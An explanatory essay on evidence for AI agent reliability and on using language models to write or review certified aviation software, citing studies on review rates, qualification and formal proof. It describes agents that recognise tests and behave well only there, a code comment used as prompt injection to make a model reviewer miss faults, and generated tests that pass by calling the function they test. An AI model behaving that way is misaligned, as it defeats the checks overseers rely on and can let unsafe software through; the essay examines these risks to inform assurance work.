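Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of its tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Of 30,000 clean results, only 3,000 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so they would support a failure rate of one in 1,000, not one in 10,000. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the unrecognized tests are a fair sample. The tests that matter most, which tempt an agent to do something forbidden such as using a password somebody has left exposed, may be the easiest to recognize.

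Developers look for signs that a model recognizes a test, for example in the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI saw more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model's similar results on alignment tests are weaker evidence of how it behaves in service. Testers can't correct for this just by excluding the tests that a model recognized, since it may recognize a test without writing so. Recognition also doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't recognized the test.

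More testing of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would conservative Bayesian inference, because both assume that the failure rate is the same in tests as in real work. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real tasks. They can also collect evidence from real use, starting with a few low-risk tasks and allowing more as the failure-free record grows. Rushby and colleagues suggest that an aircraft fleet gathers evidence in much the same way. But a company that learns from real use will also suffer real failures, so the early tasks must be ones where it can tolerate failure.

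### Uses that need much less than one in a billion

Outside airliners, many uses of software can tolerate failure rates that testers can measure. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems to depend less heavily on their software. They cite draft British guidance for nuclear power stations, which did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Other safety mechanisms had to supply the rest of the protection. Testers could show that failure rate with 30,000 trials without a failure, the same number as in the agent's case.

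People may also be worse at the job than the software. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could reduce the existing risk because human surgeons make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues similarly consider vehicles for farms and industrial sites. To show a failure rate of at most one per 1,000 miles, a company with strong prior evidence would need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

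There is a good case for requiring a measured failure rate where one can be obtained. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk that a measured failure rate would reveal. Aviation leaves failure rates out of its rules for flight software because they are so hard to measure. Many AI agents don't have that problem, so aviation's practice isn't a good reason to leave failure rates out of the rules for them.

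But an acceptable failure rate per task depends on how many tasks the agent handles. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks and handles a million a day will fail about 100 times a day. If each failure is a $40 refund to the wrong customer, the company loses about $4,000 a day and can probably accept that. If each failure exposes a customer's medical records, the company needs either a much lower rate, which it may not be able to demonstrate, or a system in which the agent can't access the records.

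## Can a language model write or check certified software?

Engineers use language models to draft requirements, code and tests. DO-178C and DO-330 have no special rules for such models, so what a team must show depends on how it uses the model and what other checks it does.

### Writing code that people verify

Suppose an engineer gives a language model the low-level requirements for the ground spoilers and asks for C code. A colleague reviews the code against the requirements and the coding standard, and testers run tests they wrote from the requirements. A human programmer's code would go through the same checks. The team has not skipped any activity that DO-178C requires, so the model needs no qualification.

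The checks have to be complete, though, because the model might add a rule nobody asked for, such as using a sensor's last valid reading when its signal fails. If a landing gear sensor failed just before takeoff, the program would still treat that leg as carrying weight in flight. Under DO-178C this rule is a derived requirement, and safety engineers must examine it. A programmer who adds such a rule usually knows it and can report it, but when a model adds one, somebody has to notice it in the code.

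In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) argues that teams should track everything a model generates and whether anyone has reviewed it. Otherwise, he says, they would have to qualify the model under DO-330, which he calls "currently not feasible for LLMs". His company, Astra Labs, sells software for this kind of tracking. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) also wants to keep a human in the loop until the qualification standard is updated. He works for Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft computers.

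Charrier lists using an AI tool to work out what existing code is meant to do and write the missing requirements, and this use needs particular care. If the code contains a mistake, the new requirements may describe the mistake, and the code will then comply with them. Reviewers would have to compare the requirements with what the aircraft needs, not with the code.

### Generating code that nobody fully checks

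If the team reviews only some of the generated files and relies on the rest, the model falls under criterion 1, because it could put an error into the aircraft. For level A software, it would need TQL-1.

A conventional code generator's requirements define the code for every block in a diagram, but nobody can write such a rule for every English sentence an engineer might type. Even if a model's developer disclosed the whole design, the training data and the weights, a tester couldn't use them to work out the correct output. The problem remains for less critical software, because even at level D, criterion 1 calls for TQL-4, which requires a description of every function of the tool.

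Teams can avoid qualifying an ordinary generator by checking its output with a qualified program. But that program also needs a definition of correct output, and there usually isn't one for a request in English.

### Reviewing code in place of a person

A model that only reviews code cannot insert an error. If the team claims credit only for the review, criterion 3 applies, and the model needs only TQL-5. The team could do all the qualification work without evidence from the model's developer, so TQL-5 looks reachable.

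The operational requirements would have to list the defects the model must find, such as reversed comparisons, missing conditions and invalid signals that the code doesn't handle. They would also have to limit the input, perhaps to C functions of up to 200 lines supplied with their requirements. Under DO-330, the list must also be sufficient for the activity the tool replaces. That is hard to establish here, because good human reviewers also notice problems that no one thought to list.

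A language model is harder to test than a conventional analyser, which follows fixed rules. If an analyser finds a possible division by zero in a few well-chosen samples, engineers can explain why it will find others. A language model might catch a reversed comparison in one function and miss the same mistake after someone renames the variables. The team therefore needs enough samples for a statistical claim. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses at most 1% of one kind of defect, the team would need it to find all the defects in a sample of 299. Ten kinds of defect would take about 3,000 samples.

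DO-330 does not require that figure; the aim is at least as much confidence as the replaced process gave. A fair test would therefore give the same samples to experienced human reviewers, and the model might do better than they do. The samples should include real defects from past projects, because people can plant only the mistakes they think of. They should also include correct code, because engineers would soon stop reading the model's reports if it raised ten false alarms for every real defect. The team would need to keep the samples private, or a later model might have seen them in training.

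Charrier objects that AI results are probabilistic, while qualified tools are expected to be deterministic and predictable. A team can make a model more deterministic by always taking the most probable next word and keeping the hardware and software fixed. The same input should then give the same output, which is enough to meet DO-178B's definition of determinism. But the model would not be predictable, because a small change to a comment in the code could change its verdict.

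If the team allows the output to vary, it has to repeat the tests. Suppose the model finds a certain defect in nine runs out of ten. If the runs were independent, a team that ran the model three times and combined the reports would miss that defect in one review out of 1,000. The combined reports would contain more false alarms, though, and the model may miss other defects every time.

### Freezing the model and its prompt

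Under DO-330, the tool would include the model, the prompt, the settings and the program that chooses which files the model sees. A change to any of these could change the results. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that an applicant who wants to reuse a qualification has to prove that the conditions are equivalent.

A team that uses an online service may be unable to prove this, because the vendor can change the model or the computers that run it. As with the server agent, the team could either run its own copy of the weights, which rules out models that vendors offer only online, or repeat its 3,000 samples after every update, which is practical if a computer can mark the answers.

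The code under review is also part of the model's input, so a comment such as "the safety team has already checked these limits" might make the model less likely to report a fault in the lines below it. Under NASA's software engineering handbook, projects should assess AI systems for this kind of weakness, called prompt injection, and filter their inputs and outputs. Removing all comments would stop them from misleading the model, but reviewers sometimes need them to understand the code.

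DO-330 also requires the user to analyse the tool's known problems. The maker of an ordinary analyser might publish a list, with entries such as "does not examine recursive functions". A language model's weaknesses are tendencies that its developer may not have discovered, so the team would have to build its own list by recording every defect that the model missed and a later test found. The team could then stop claiming credit for the model's checks for those kinds of defect, but it could not correct the model as a vendor corrects a program.

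At TQL-5, an undiscovered weakness in the model is tolerable because the other reviews and tests remain. If the team drops some of those tests because the model found nothing, criterion 2 applies. For level A and B software, the model would then need to meet TQL-4, which it can't for the same reason as before. But at levels C and D, criterion 2 requires only TQL-5, so a team could test a language model as a black box and use its findings to justify doing less checking on software whose failure could injure people. The committee wrote this rule in 2011 with conventional tools in mind, and an authority would have good reason to ask for more.

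### When one model writes and checks

The qualification tests would measure how well the model finds other people's mistakes, but in service it might be reviewing its own. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one function out of 100, and a second copy, acting as reviewer, finds 95% of planted errors. If the two made mistakes independently, a serious error would get through in one function out of 2,000. But if 30% of the errors came from misreading a requirement in a way the reviewer shares, the reviewer would miss all of those and 5% of the rest. An error would then get through in about one function out of 300, nearly seven times as often.

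Like Knight and Leveson's students, two different models may share mistakes, because much of their training data is the same. A team that wants credit for an AI reviewer should therefore test it on errors the writing model has actually made.

In an example from Seres, an engineer asks a model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated test calculates the expected temperature by calling the same function, so it passes however wrong the conversion is. DO-178C forbids this by requiring testers to derive expected results from the requirements.

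Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests would prevent that mistake, but the code and tests could still share a misreading of the requirement. If the requirement includes the phrase "when the main landing gear carries weight", the code and tests might be written to require weight on both legs when the engineers meant either leg, and the tests would pass. A second session with the same model might satisfy a careless reading of DO-178C's rule on independence, but it would not provide the fresh judgement the rule is meant to ensure.

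### What authorities and standards bodies have published

In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. An organization that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C already applies much the same test to airborne software. EASA's version applies to approved organizations generally, and each area of aviation would use its own criteria to decide which tools need qualification. The paper does not specify what evidence would be enough to qualify a language model.

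EASA also warns that people may trust an AI system too much, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The warning is about AI systems in general, but it applies equally to a reviewer who approves generated code after a quick look.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper covers large language models and would allow ready-made ones under strict limits on how critical the application is. But the Concept Paper's framework is for AI that people use in operations. Waller's slides show "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of EASA's work until 2027, alongside the Concept Paper and the rulemaking.

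ISO/IEC TS 22440, an international technical specification now in draft, may be more specific. BSI, the British standards body, lists the use of AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions" as part of the specification's scope, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part devoted to guidance. *AI-based Tooling*, a set of slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Aviation authorities would still have to decide whether to accept the specification.

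The FAA's 2024 roadmap mentions that AI applications could generate documents for the present certification process, but it does not promise credit for this use. NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) quote the remark in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* as part of the "buzz" about AI in certification, and examine whether any scientific evidence supported it. Their March 2025 report, as quoted by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, concluded that "much remains to be demonstrated" before language models could be considered fit to write or assess assurance arguments.

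### Experiments on writing code and tests

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots to write C++ code that calculates checksums, which detect corrupted data. Umer told them to comply fully with MISRA C++, a coding standard for critical software, then used a static analyser to count the violations.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did the code compile? |
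|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied with the coding rules, although the prompt explicitly asked for it. The totals make the code look worse than it was, because 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. When Umer pointed out a violation in the checksum code itself, ChatGPT corrected it. The experiment used one prompt and models that newer ones have replaced, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a team would get now. Breaches of coding rules are also the easiest errors to deal with, because an ordinary analyser finds them.

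*Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (Lalchandani, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system that uses Boeing AI. Fine-tuned language models write high-level and low-level requirements, and the system derives tests from those requirements. The developers measure the tests by putting single faults into sample models and checking whether the tests detect them. A team that wanted to qualify an AI reviewer would need a similar measurement. But if the AI misunderstands the original documents, its requirements and tests will contain the same misunderstanding, and planting faults in the design will not reveal it.

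In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for SAE's annual congress in April, Thomas and Wagner (2026) looked at uses of language models throughout safety engineering. They classify each use by how independently the model works, how much effect an error could have, and how easily people can see what is in the output. The last matters a great deal for review, because an engineer can see a wrong variable in a ten-line function much more easily than a missing hazard in a 300-page analysis. Thomas and Wagner expect substantial benefits, but consider the models a significant source of development risk without proper safeguards. They warn against both relying on the models too much and rejecting them without good reason.

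### Experiments on reviewing safety cases

Language models are a tempting tool for safety cases because these can be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions one for an air traffic control system that may exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. With that much material, human reviewers may concentrate on the presentation and neglect the argument.

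Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into logical rules and used them to prompt four models to review safety cases from healthcare, cars and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind. The models found some real problems, but they sometimes made things up or wrote comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. The scores don't measure what share of the flaws a model misses, which a team would need to know to qualify it as a reviewer.

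Human reviewers are not a firm standard for comparison. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed how two safety experts had rated 171 defeaters written by a language model. The defeaters challenged safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 separately for what was wrong, where it was and why it mattered.

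Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest kappa was 0.442. The two experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters on why the problem mattered in the cruise control case, but kappa was slightly below zero. Both had given most defeaters the top score, so they would often have agreed by chance.

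The researchers then trained a program on ratings the experts agreed on, and it matched the individual experts more consistently than they matched each other. Using the program makes the ratings more uniform, but it can't show that they are right. If two experts overlook the same problem, a program trained on the ratings they agree on will learn to overlook it too.

### Can people keep up with the code?

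The simplest way to use a language model under DO-178C is to have people verify everything it writes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports on a company where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit for review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

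The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their percentage share, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. Later there were 310 in the same length of time, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting work bypass human review, not by reviewing faster.

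When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken them seriously. They wrote about 9% more comments than on other changes, and the changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. If each change needs more attention and there are three times as many changes, doubling the number of reviewers will not be enough.

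*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, so AI authorship may not be what lowers the review rate. Review was more clearly lacking for developers who run fleets of agents. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes, compared with about 50% in early 2024.

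None of these projects had to follow DO-178C. An aviation team cannot skip a required review, so extra code would wait until somebody had time to read it. Managers might then press the reviewers to hurry, and a signed checklist would not show whether a reviewer spent an hour on a file or two minutes.

A language model can translate code much faster than a person can review it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for six hours a day, reading that many lines in 11 days would take about 41 reviewers. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

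The project relied on other checks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel, and that each change went through two adversarial reviews before the agents committed it. The main rewriting took about two days, too little time for people to have read it all. Afterward, the compiler found about 1,600 errors. The agents had not been allowed to run the compiler while they worked, and some of the errors concerned how parts of the program depended on each other. Even so, a conventional program immediately found many errors that remained after two reviews of every change.

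The new version of Bun could also be checked unusually well, because the existing tests did not depend on the program's language and the old version had already established most of the expected results. According to Sumner, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found evidence of this in his own copy. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". That is a good result for a tool whose users can report a bug and wait for a fix, but a few weeks of ordinary use would be very little evidence for software that controls an aircraft.

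### Proofs that a small program can check

Machine-checked proof could remove much of the reading that reviewers do. The model writes the code together with a mathematical proof that the code meets a formal specification. A small conventional program then checks every step and rejects the proof if it contains an error, so the model doesn't have to be trusted. The checker is the tool that needs qualification, and its developers can write down exactly what it does. It also can't repeat the model's misreading of an English requirement, because it applies fixed logical rules and doesn't use the English text.

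For a program the size of Bun, checking the proofs would take computer time instead of dozens of reviewers. Writing the proofs used to be the main obstacle, since proving even one compiler correct took years. If language models can write proofs as quickly as they write code, many more projects could use the method.

But the proof shows only that the program meets the specification. Suppose the specification says that the ground spoilers extend only when the pilot has armed them and at least one landing gear leg is carrying weight. A program that never extends the spoilers satisfies it. Someone has to notice that the specification must also require the spoilers to extend when both conditions are true. A model can also make its proof easier by assuming that the sensor signals are always valid. The checker will accept this assumption, so a person has to read the assumptions as well.

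Language models can help write specifications too. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0 with ESBMC, a program that checks C code against formal conditions. The study gave the models English requirements and the matching code for control problems from Lockheed Martin, including a monitor for redundant signals. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, could not do any of the tasks. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes approaches that use only prompts from those that include a verifier. A verifier can find a mismatch between the code and the formal specification, but it will miss a misread requirement if one model made the same mistake in both.

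Reading the specification can be much less work than reading the code, especially when a short rule governs a long program. The saving is smaller when the specification must contain nearly as much detail as the program. Some needs are also hard to express formally, such as a warning that a tired pilot will understand at once. A correct proof about MCAS on the 737 MAX would only have confirmed that the software did what Boeing had specified.
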